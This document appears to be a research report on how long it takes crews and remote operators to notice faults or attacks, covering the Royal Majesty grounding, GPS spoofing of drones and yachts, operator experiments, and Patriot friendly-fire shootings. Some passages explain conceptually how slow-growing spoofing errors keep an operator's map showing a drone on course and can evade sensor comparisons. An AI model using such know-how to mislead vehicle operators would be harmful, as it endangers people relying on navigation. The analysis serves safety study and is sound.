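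The officers could have found the error by checking the GPS against the Loran-C receiver. Near Bermuda, they expected the two positions to differ by up to a mile, so at the average rate of drift the difference would have looked suspicious after about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them twice on the second afternoon and found a difference of about a mile. By then the error was probably much larger, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. The GPS had worked well for more than three years, and the officers' trust in it is a clear case of automation complacency.

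For most of the voyage, the view outside could not help, because there was only open ocean to see. That changed on the evening of 10 June:

- **About 18:45:** The radar showed an object where the chief officer expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. The glare of the setting sun kept him from checking by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.
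- **About 20:30:** Lookouts reported a yellow light and, soon afterwards, several high red lights. There were radio towers with red lights on Nantucket Island, which ships in the lanes normally can't see. The second officer, who was now in charge of the bridge, took no action.
- **About 21:45:** The captain asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. He said yes, although he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on course.
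- **Shortly after 22:10:** A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer again took no action.
- **About 22:20:** The ship suddenly swerved and leaned to one side. The captain felt it in his office and ran to the bridge, where he switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away.
- **22:25:** The ship ran aground before the helmsman could carry out the captain's order to turn.

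The captain did not have anyone check the GPS against Loran-C until then. About 33 and a half hours had passed since the first loss of signal, although the NTSB puts it at "more than 34 hours". Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of three metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

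The grounding shows that a crew on board does not always notice a fault early. But it does not show that a remote operator would have done better. Someone ashore would have had the same misleading map and depended on cameras to see the red lights. The lookouts saw those lights almost two hours before the grounding, which left plenty of time to turn the ship. They told the second officer, but he trusted the map instead.

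The ship had a full crew but a highly automated bridge, and the NTSB blamed the delay partly on the officers' passive role as monitors. This supports the view that automation lengthens detection delay and weakens the idea that people on board can make up for it. Still, a single accident can't show how long the delay typically is. The NTSB investigated this voyage because the ship ran aground, and it would rarely report on a crew that found a loose antenna cable after an hour.

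### False signals can turn the crew's corrections against them

The autopilot did the steering on the Royal Majesty, but in 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin showed that an attacker can also exploit a crew's own corrections. The team sent false GPS signals to a large yacht in the Mediterranean, making it appear to drift to one side. The crew steered back towards the planned route on the display, which took the yacht off its true course without setting off an alarm.

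Steering by hand can help people notice when a vehicle responds wrongly, but this advantage was limited in the yacht test because the yacht responded correctly to every movement of the helm and only the position on the display was false. The test was a planned demonstration, so it can't show how long an unsuspecting crew would have taken to notice.

### Crewed aircraft in service

Some faults give a flight crew nothing to see, hear or feel. In March 2011, a Delta Air Lines aircraft took off without a working transponder, the radio that reports an aircraft's position to controllers and other aircraft. Smith and colleagues report that the fault went unnoticed for ten minutes, during which the aircraft came too close to three others. They also cite a 2006 collision over Brazil in which a failed transponder played a part. A transponder fault doesn't affect how the aircraft flies, so being on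 board gives the pilots little advantage unless they check the transponder's status.

Durieux and colleagues describe a recent surge in spoofing of aircraft in service, including politically motivated attacks in Europe, and modelled their Fort Myers flight on a real case. Such incidents are hard to use as evidence about delay because a crew can report when a display began to look wrong but usually can't know when the first false signal arrived. On the Royal Majesty, investigators could date the fault to the minute only because an automatic log had recorded the receiver's output.

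Many military aircraft and airliners carry an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own measured movements. A spoofer can't falsify those measurements by radio, so the crew can use them to check the GPS position. But some aircraft use GPS to correct the inertial position. If the system accepts a false GPS position, the two positions will agree, as the autopilot and the GPS receiver did on the Royal Majesty.

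## How quickly does a remote operator notice?

Experiments suggest that remote operators can usually tell a false position from a true one when an alert prompts them to check. It is much less clear how soon they would notice without an alert. Most experimenters measured whether people judged correctly rather than how quickly, so their results include no time to compare with the 47 seconds that student pilots needed in the simulator.

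### What a remote operator loses

A remote operator has to read from a display what a pilot on board would feel or hear, such as an engine running rough. A drop in engine speed appears as a changing number, which the operator will miss unless they look at it or an alarm sounds. The drone's camera shows a narrow part of the scene and often points at a target on the ground, so the operator may not see the horizon or the wings.

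Remote operators can't feel the aircraft, but for some faults this makes little difference. A crew on board can't feel a dead transponder either. In cloud, remote operators have a small advantage, because an onboard pilot's sense of balance can give a false impression of the aircraft's motion.

The link also delays everything the operator sees. Long-range military drones often communicate through satellites about 36,000 kilometres up. A signal travels at least 72,000 kilometres up to the satellite and down again, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. A command takes that long to reach the drone, and the picture showing its effect takes as long to return, so the operator waits about half a second, at best, to see how the drone responds. Video compression, encryption and ground relays add to this, and the total can exceed a second.

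An extra second of delay hardly matters for a slow drift, because a drone moving sideways at 5 metres a second travels only 5 metres in that time. The delay matters more close to the ground. It also makes steering by hand less useful for noticing a control failure. Unlike Wickens and Kessel's volunteers, a drone operator usually can't feel a change in the controls through the stick. The operator also sees the drone's response late, and so may mistake a failing control for a slow link.

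### Why the map shows a spoofed drone on course

GPS World's *Drone Hack* explains that in a University of Texas drone test at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012, the team's transmitter influenced the position, velocity and time that the drone's receiver calculated. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to send the drone commands, because the autopilot steers to correct whatever error the receiver reports.

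Suppose the false signals shift the reported position by an error *e*:

reported position = true position + *e*

The autopilot steers until the reported position matches the planned one. The drone's true position is then:

true position = planned position − *e*

If the error *e* in the drone's reported position is 300 metres to the east, the drone ends up 300 metres west of its route. The operator's map plots the reported position, so it still shows the drone on the route. A larger *e* takes the drone further away but leaves the map unchanged. The operator can't detect the error from the map, however closely they watch it.

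An operator might still notice a clumsy attack, because the reported position would jump before the autopilot could correct it. A careful attacker instead adds small errors that grow slowly. According to Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, such an attacker can also evade automatic comparisons between sensors by compromising enough of the sensors.

To find the error, the operator needs information from a source other than the GPS receiver, such as the camera. If the map puts the drone over a motorway junction and the camera shows fields, something is wrong. But this works only if the video is genuine and the ground has features the operator can recognise. Over open sea, a camera would help as little as the view from the bridge did on the Royal Majesty.

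### Eavesdropping changes nothing on the screen

Some attacks produce no discrepancy for the operator to notice. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used cheap, commercially available software to intercept video from American drones. American forces had learned of the interception from recordings on a captured militant's laptop. Receiving a signal doesn't alter it, so the operators' video looked the same as before.

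The textbook chapter *Case Studies in Risk for UAS* makes the same point with a 2016 case in which Israeli authorities arrested a 22-year-old Palestinian on suspicion of hacking into military drones. The victim of an interception has no straightforward way to know about it, so a more attentive operator would not have noticed sooner in either case.

### Operators usually judge correctly when an alert tells them to check

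*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) tested how well 36 volunteers aged 19 to 34 could detect cyber-attacks on drones by comparing the camera picture with the map. Each volunteer supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. The drones flew themselves between targets. The volunteers kept them out of hazard areas and, whenever a drone reached a target, counted the road intersections in its camera picture.

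A simulated spoofing attack occasionally turned a drone 30 to 60 degrees off course. A notification identifying the drone appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. The volunteer could then compare the drone's camera picture with the map and either send the drone home or dismiss the notification. Each volunteer received 15 notifications over the two sessions, seven of which were false alarms.

The volunteers recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. In 47 of the 72 sessions (65%), they identified more than 80% of the events correctly, and in 23 of those they made no mistakes. They had practised with the simulator for 18 minutes but had no dedicated training in spotting attacks.

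According to the abstract, only 17% of participants lost a drone through a wrong judgement, but that figure is probably too low. The paper reports 12 such participants out of 36, which is 33%. Twelve is 17% of the 72 sessions, so the percentage seems to refer to sessions.

Elfar and colleagues describe 641 checks by 36 participants in the same simulator, apparently from the same experiment. They sorted the checks by what people compared:

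| Feature compared | Share of checks | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a change from land to sea | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as an unusual building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Overall, about 17% of the checks led to a wrong judgement. Checks against roads had the lowest error rate, but participants chose what to compare, so they may have used roads mainly where the roads were distinctive and easy to compare.

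The order of steps in a check may matter less. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two dominant strategies from the participants' actions and found no significant difference in how often each led to a correct answer.

The 2018 paper gives no average time in seconds, but it reports that participants who took longer to decide were right less often (r = −0.375). Zhu and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that early detection is better. It could equally mean that people who find the comparison difficult are both slower and less accurate, in which case telling them to hurry would not help.

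A smaller test by Elfar and colleagues suggests that hurrying can impair judgment. Participants saw a picture of a target and chose which of two other pictures they were less likely to confuse with it. Those with a tight time limit showed no clear preference and said they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to inspect the lower one.

### Prompted checks say little about unprompted ones

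In the Duke experiment, the simulated monitor detected each attack and warned the volunteers, who only had to confirm or reject the warning. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out the vigilance decrement and change blindness, the failure to notice a visible change, because the notification made them irrelevant. The 78% is therefore the chance that a person judges correctly after a monitor raises an alarm. It doesn't show how soon the same person would have thought to look without one.

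The attacks were also easier to see than a careful attacker's would be. At an assumed speed of 50 metres a second, a drone that turns 30 degrees off course moves sideways at 25 metres a second, so it would be 375 metres off its route after 15 seconds. A slower drift of 5 metres a second would take 75 seconds to reach the same distance, and the camera picture might look about right for much of that time.

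More than half of the notifications concerned real attacks, whereas on ordinary flights almost every check would concern a healthy drone. If operators made 1,000 checks, only one drone was under attack, and they misjudged healthy drones as often as the volunteers misjudged false alarms (16%), they would recall about 160 drones unnecessarily. They would soon want stronger evidence before acting, so they would take longer to notice real attacks.

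The volunteers judged notifications about equally well with three drones and with six, but each notification named the drone, so they didn't have to search for it. The volunteers had no such help with the hazard areas. The total damage to the drones in a session more than tripled, from an average of 9.6 with three drones to 31.4 with six, on the simulator's own scale.

### Operators respond slowly to attacks, or respond to the wrong thing

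*Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Stutts, 2020) found that people, whatever their background, took significantly longer to respond to cyber events at a general-purpose drone control station. Response time includes diagnosis and decision, so the extra time may not have come from late detection.

Stutts also found that people who didn't play video games performed worse than both gamers and aviators, who were about equal. Gaming experience was associated with better judgements in the Duke experiment too, although only two of the 36 volunteers played daily. The US Navy requires operators of its larger drones to train in crewed aircraft, and Stutts suggests that results like these could inform discussion of that rule.

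Willingness to suspect an attack may be as important as skill. In Gay's *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Air Force personnel supervised a simulated unmanned vehicle with the help of Sentinel, an automatic attack detector. An alert from Sentinel could lead them to look for more information, which could then raise their suspicion, but the alert alone did not make them suspicious. More suspicious operators tended to respond faster.

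An attacker can also send the operator a false warning. *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones* (Alhaddad, 2021), a master's thesis from Tallinn, tested this using the radio messages that aircraft send to broadcast their positions. These messages are unencrypted, so an attacker can fake them to make a nonexistent aircraft appear. Fifty people, 39 of whom had never flown a drone, flew a simulated drone carrying a donor organ to a hospital. They did not know that the experiment involved an attack. About three and a half minutes after take-off, a message warned them that an aircraft was approaching and told them to land immediately. The message appeared twice more, at 30-second intervals.

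Alhaddad analysed 41 of the flights. Fifteen people landed after the first warning and five after the second, while 21 flew on to the hospital. Some of those who flew on considered the mission more important. Others pointed out that the drone's camera showed no other aircraft. They had checked the warning against an independent source, as the Duke volunteers did, but a single camera can miss an aircraft approaching from behind or above.

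The people who landed noticed the message but not the attack, much like the pilots who obeyed the false radio beacon. Flying on does not prove that someone saw through the deception either. All 17 Estonians landed, compared with three of the 24 people from other countries, and Alhaddad could not explain the difference. He also excluded eight people who found the scenario too unrealistic, all of whom had flown on. If he had kept them, 59% would have ignored the warnings instead of 51%. The experiment measured whether people obeyed a warning, so it provides no detection time.

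### Watching several drones in turn

When one person supervises several drones, a faulty drone may have to wait for attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue that any estimate of how many drones a person can control must include such waits, because they could lead to a system failure. A drone may wait while the operator works out what it needs, while the operator deals with other drones, or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs anything. Only the last is detection delay in the strict sense, and Cummings and Mitchell found that it caused the most waiting in their model.

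A simple calculation shows how the number of drones affects this delay. An operator looks at *N* drones in a fixed order and spends *s* seconds on each, so they return to any given drone every *N* × *s* seconds. A fault that begins at a random moment waits half a round, on average, for the next look. If each look reveals the fault with probability *p*, the operator needs 1/*p* looks on average. Every look after the first costs another full round. The mean delay is therefore:

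½ × *N* × *s* + (1/*p* − 1) × *N* × *s* = *N* × *s* × (1/*p* − ½)

If an operator spends 30 seconds checking each drone in turn, and each check has an 80% chance of revealing a fault, the mean detection delay is 90 seconds for four drones and 450 seconds for 20. After those delays, a drone drifting at 5 metres a second would be 450 metres off course in a group of four and 2.25 kilometres off course in a group of 20.

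The 80% is close to the Duke result for real attacks, but those volunteers knew which drone to suspect. An operator on a routine round may glance at the fuel and the map and never compare the map with the camera. If they make that comparison on one look in ten and would then spot the fault 80% of the time, *p* falls to 8%:

| Drones watched | Mean delay if every look includes the comparison | Mean delay if one look in ten does |
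|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 90 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 1 hour |
| 20 | 7 minutes 30 seconds | 2 hours |

Going from four drones to 20 makes the delay five times as long, while skipping the comparison on nine looks out of ten makes it sixteen times as long. On these figures, an operator with a single drone who rarely compares the two pictures would notice later than an operator with ten drones who always compares them.

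These results depend on several assumptions:

- The fault lasts until someone finds it, and no alarm sounds.
- The operator keeps to the order and gives every drone the same time.
- A look that reveals the fault does so immediately.
- Each look is independent of the previous ones, with the same chance of success.

The last assumption is the weakest, because misses tend to repeat, as they did on the Royal Majesty. If some operators never make the comparison, their delay has no upper limit and an average means little.

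The chance of success also changes over time when the error starts small. Suppose the camera picture looks right until the drone is 300 metres off course. If the drone drifts at 5 metres a second, this adds one minute to the mean delay, which becomes 2.5 minutes for an operator with four drones and 8.5 minutes for one with 20. If it drifts at half a metre a second, the added time is ten minutes, and the delays become 11.5 and 17.5 minutes. At the slower speed, an operator with five times as many drones takes only about one and a half times as long to notice.

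An alarm that names the faulty drone would largely remove the effect of *N*, because the operator could go straight to that drone.

### Busy operators and bored ones

The calculation assumes that the operator never tires or gets distracted. Experiments with simulated drones give some idea of how people differ from this ideal.

*Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) centres on how the tasks added by a second drone compete for attention. In a 2005 article, the same researchers had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to fly the mission, search for targets and watch for system failures. A spoken or sounded alert helped them with the failures and with flying the mission, and an autopilot helped with flying and with the search for targets. Automation can thus free attention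 for a drone operator too, but these aids were reliable, and the benefit might be lost if the autopilot sometimes failed without warning.

Highly automated drones can also leave the operator with too little to do. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) studied long periods of low workload on a simulated mission in which an operator, assisted by an automatic planner, used a network of unmanned vehicles to find, track and destroy targets. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) found that participants spent almost half the time distracted during four-hour sessions in which the system needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

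Distraction did not always ruin their performance. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best, although he was distracted for almost a third of the session. He returned his attention to the task at regular intervals. This can work well for a lasting fault, because someone who looks away for five minutes at a time and then checks carefully would find it within about five minutes. But a brief fault could come and go unseen, like a double jump in Mackworth's clock test.

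Drone work also differs from the clock test because an operator with several drones has to switch between subtasks and has automation to help, as *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) emphasises. The decline Mackworth measured may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a drone operator's attention fades. Switching could keep the operator alert, or it could mean they are looking at the wrong drone when a fault appears.

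### Two crashes that began at the ground controls

In some accidents, remote crews have missed or misread conditions that people on board could have felt or heard. In April 2006 a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, the type of drone the US Air Force flies as the MQ-9 Reaper, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the pilot's console locked up and he moved control to a second one, where a lever was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. He shut down the link so that the drone would follow its stored lost-link instructions, but without an engine it kept descending.

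In December 2012 an Air Force Reaper stalled and crashed in Nevada. Air Force investigators found that the throttle in the ground station had the wrong settings, so every position except fully forward produced reverse thrust. The crew did not recognise this, whereas pilots on board would probably have felt the aircraft slow down sharply.

In both accidents the aircraft responded to the settings it received from the ground, so a monitor that checked only for broken parts on board would have found none. The Nogales pilot noticed a symptom while the drone was still flying but, like the crew of Air France 447, failed to work out what was wrong.

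## Why do operators miss warnings that are on their screens?

An operator can look at a sign of trouble and still not recognise the problem. To recognise it, the operator has to notice the sign, believe it and explain it correctly. The student pilots who mistook false GPS data for a broken instrument noticed the sign and believed it, but explained it incorrectly.

In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes a navigation display so crowded and hard to interpret that the crew ignored its alerts. The sailors on the bridge were also badly fatigued, so the display was only part of the cause.

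In 1988 the crew of another American warship, the Vincennes, did read their display but drew the wrong conclusion. They reported that an aircraft was descending, and the ship shot it down. The aircraft was an Iranian airliner that had been climbing. According to one account in *Machine Failing*, the ship's combat system had automatically given the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, without alerting anyone. Crew members who called up the old number would have seen accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

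### Testers broke into weapon systems and nobody noticed

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), its auditors read reports on weapons that the Pentagon had tested between 2012 and 2017. In these tests a friendly team attacks the system, partly to see whether its operators notice. Often they did not:

- One test team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it.
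- One report recorded that nobody discovered the team even though it was deliberately "noisy" and made no attempt to hide. GAO does not say whether this was the same test.
- Some intrusion detectors (programs that look for unusual activity) correctly flagged the team, but the users didn't know that they had.
- One detector also flagged the team correctly, but it was always "red". Warnings were so common that operators had stopped reacting to them.
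- One team rebooted a system so that it briefly couldn't do its job. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.
- Several systems recorded the team's activity in their logs, but the operators did not review them. One system had no written procedure for doing so.

In several of these cases, software had detected the attack, so the detection delay may have been short. The operators lost time afterwards because the alarm did not reach them or they did not believe it.

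The figure of several weeks probably underestimates how long a real attacker could stay hidden. Pentagon officials told GAO that most such tests last between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests end on schedule even if nobody has noticed the team. In the 2014 breach of the US government's personnel office, the hackers stayed inside for at least 14 months, though that was an office network and not a weapon.

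GAO's review doesn't show how often operators miss attacks, because it gave examples but didn't count the tests in which operators noticed. GAO also warned that each example applied to only one system, and that developers might have fixed the weaknesses before the weapon entered service. In one test, operators did notice the intrusion and tried to block it, but the test team easily got around them.

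These results are old, and later public findings only partly update them. GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing, but that some weapon contracts initially had no cybersecurity requirements. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio critically disrupted missions in fiscal year 2023. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that two of 24 defence computing programmes had no strategy for reducing cyber threats, but these were business systems.

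DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) treats operators' experience of military systems as more important than ever. It calls for better measurement of usability, workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure them. Surveys can show that operators felt overloaded, but they are much less useful for missed warnings, since people can't report a warning they never noticed. DOT&E also had too little data to judge how well the systems US Cyber Command uses in its own operations would withstand an attack. None of these findings shows whether operators now notice attacks sooner than they did in 2017.

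### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

The operators who ignored a permanently red detector may have been acting on experience. Suppose that a system comes under attack once in 10,000 operating hours, that its detector catches 99% of attacks, and that it also raises one false alarm every 10 hours. These figures are invented. In 10,000 hours, the detector raises 0.99 real alarms on average and 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is:

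0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

About one alarm in a thousand is real, although the detector almost never misses an attack. Making it perfect at catching attacks would barely change this. Reducing the false alarms changes it a great deal:

| One false alarm every | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 hours | 100 | About 1 in 100 |
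| 1,000 hours | 10 | About 1 in 11 |
| 10,000 hours | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

An operator who spends 1,500 hours a year at the console of the first system would deal with 150 false alarms a year and see a real attack about once every seven years, so many operators would move to another job before seeing one.

The main obstacle to checking every alarm is staying as careful on the eight-hundredth as on the first, rather than finding the time. At five minutes each, 1,000 checks take about 83 hours, less than 1% of the 10,000 hours. But if the operator becomes less careful, the delay grows quickly. Suppose an attack sets off a new alarm every ten minutes for as long as it lasts. An operator who checks every alarm finds the attack at the first one, while an operator who checks one in ten, chosen at random, finds it at the tenth on average, 90 minutes later.

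The same arithmetic applies to crashes. If a system crashes on its own every 50 hours and an attacker crashes it once every 10,000 hours, only about one crash in 200 is an attack. The operators in GAO's example had good reason to suspect a software fault first, which could let an attacker go undetected.

### Do false alarms really make people ignore real ones?

GAO's account of the red detector comes from a single test, with no comparison group using a quieter detector. Experiments give better evidence that false alarms change what people do. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, so a student whose alarms were 25% real usually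 did not respond to a real one. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people also responded more slowly to warnings that were less often right.

In the experiment, at least one alarm in four was real, and the students had little to lose by ignoring an alarm. It would take more evidence to show that operators respond the same way when only one alarm in a thousand is real. If they did, they would ignore nearly every attack.

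Frequent false alerts don't always make working professionals less responsive to real ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed nearly 500 alerts warning American air traffic controllers of aircraft on converging paths. Just under half were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored real ones or responded later. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

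The controllers could safely ignore false alerts because they could see the aircraft on radar and judge for themselves. A drone operator whose map has been spoofed can judge an alert only by checking the camera. The volunteers in the Duke experiment did this and recognised most of the real attacks, even though nearly half of their notifications were false.

How operators respond to false alarms also depends on how dangerous it would be to ignore a real one. The airline pilots who received false collision alerts in a simulator obeyed several before turning them down, presumably because ignoring a real alert could kill everyone on board. False alarms are therefore most likely to hide an attack when they are very frequent, when the operator cannot check them independently, and when ignoring one seems harmless. A detector that is always red meets the first condition and probably the third.

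### A Patriot crew believed a false warning

In the 2003 Iraq war, the operators of an American air-defence system made the opposite mistake by believing false information on their screen.

Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

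Patriot was used in Iraq mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. At 02:48 local time on 23 March (Scharre gives the date as 24 March), a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Patriot classified objects partly by their flight path, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The system then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly,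 but the Tornado did not reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

The system destroyed the aircraft three minutes after falsely classifying it, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without teaching them to identify false alarms.

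The crew also had few ways to check the display. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from headquarters. A larger crew would have had the same limited information.

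The Tornado's crew also missed a fault, in their aircraft's IFF. Ground staff had tested the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked its switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any queries during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The crew had a procedure for returning without a working IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

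### Two more incidents within about ten days

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot detected the radar correctly but mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired, so they had the batteries switch their launchers to standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without being able to shoot. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like missiles.

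The officer in charge at battalion headquarters saw the track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

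Hawley doesn't believe the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do.

### The inquiries disagreed about the causes

US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. Most of the others concerned Patriot's software, training and communications, or airspace planning.

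The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents and found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. The board criticised Patriot's operation because it was largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in 30 days.

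Those figures are a real example of the arithmetic of rare events. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Two out of 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%, but the two aircraft made up 18% of the eleven engagements. A crew that had heard only the 0.005% figure would have had good reason to trust the screen.

Hawley puts most of the blame on the Army. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley had warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and after the shootings an investigator told him he had predicted everything. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with people at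 the controls.

*Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Developers wrote the requirements years in advance and involved operators only near the end, when changes were too expensive. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the flaw or told trainees about it. According to the article, more experienced operators probably could not have done much with so little time and information.

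That doubt is reasonable for the Tornado, although the British inquiry thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly. The doubt is weaker for the F-18, because the officer gave the fatal order without realising what it would do, which better training could have prevented. Neither shooting looks like a case of fading attention, since the operators were watching and acted on what they saw.

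It was also unclear who had failed to recognise whom when friendly fire later destroyed three F-15s in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine asked whether the aircraft had failed to answer an IFF query or whether a crew or its software had failed to recognise the answer. It left open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery had fired.

### People stopped the shooting, but only after the second loss

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* describes the crews' presence more favourably, because the operators had physical access to Patriot and could disable it to prevent further shootings.

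Hawley's account supports this only in part. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put the launchers on standby, but a single order undid this about ten days later. After the F-18 was shot down, the US Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and Patriot did not fire again in that phase of the war. In both cases, people learned of the error from the loss of an aircraft, and commanders, not the operator at the screen, decided to intervene.

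Stopping the system also risked letting missiles through. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask the Air Force first, so the new rule took Patriot out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. But in the 1991 war, a Scud missile had hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting it.

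## Who notices when no operator is watching?

Patriot crews were at their controls during both fatal shootings, yet people learned of the errors from the loss of an aircraft. When nobody is watching a vehicle, that is the usual way to find out. Many attack drones fly a preset route with no data link, and in fully autonomous operation nobody could step in anyway. A fault can still come to light in four ways:

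- The vehicle's own checks detect it, though people learn of this only if the vehicle can send a report.
- A report, or the vehicle itself, fails to arrive.
- Somebody sees the effects. In 2026 debris from stray Ukrainian drones turned up in Finland. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones*, which relays a British newspaper investigation, blames false GPS signals from Russia.
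- Investigators recover the vehicle and read its records, as they did after the Royal Majesty ran aground.

### How mission length and reporting set the delay

Suppose a drone sends a report every *T* hours, and a fault silences it. Its owners must decide how many missing reports to tolerate, because a healthy drone's report can also fail to get through. If they act on the *k*-th missing report, and the fault began at a random moment between two reports, the mean delay is:

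(*k* − ½) × *T*

If a system reports hourly and operators are alerted only after three missing reports, a failure goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Alerting them after the first missing report would cut the average delay to 30 minutes, but would cause a false alarm whenever the radio drops out.

If a drone sends no reports, its owners can't learn of a fault until the mission ends, so a fault present at launch lasts the whole flight. Most of the drones in Russia's long-range attacks on Ukraine are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran. Adevărul's *Rusia își dotează dronele Shahed cu sisteme de bruiaj* (2026) gives the propeller-driven version a top speed of about 185 kilometres an hour, so it would take almost five hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away. A drone that drifted sideways at 5 metres a second for that long would end up about 88 kilometres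 from its route.

Frequent reports are no help against spoofing if they contain only the GPS position, and the delay is again as long as the mission.

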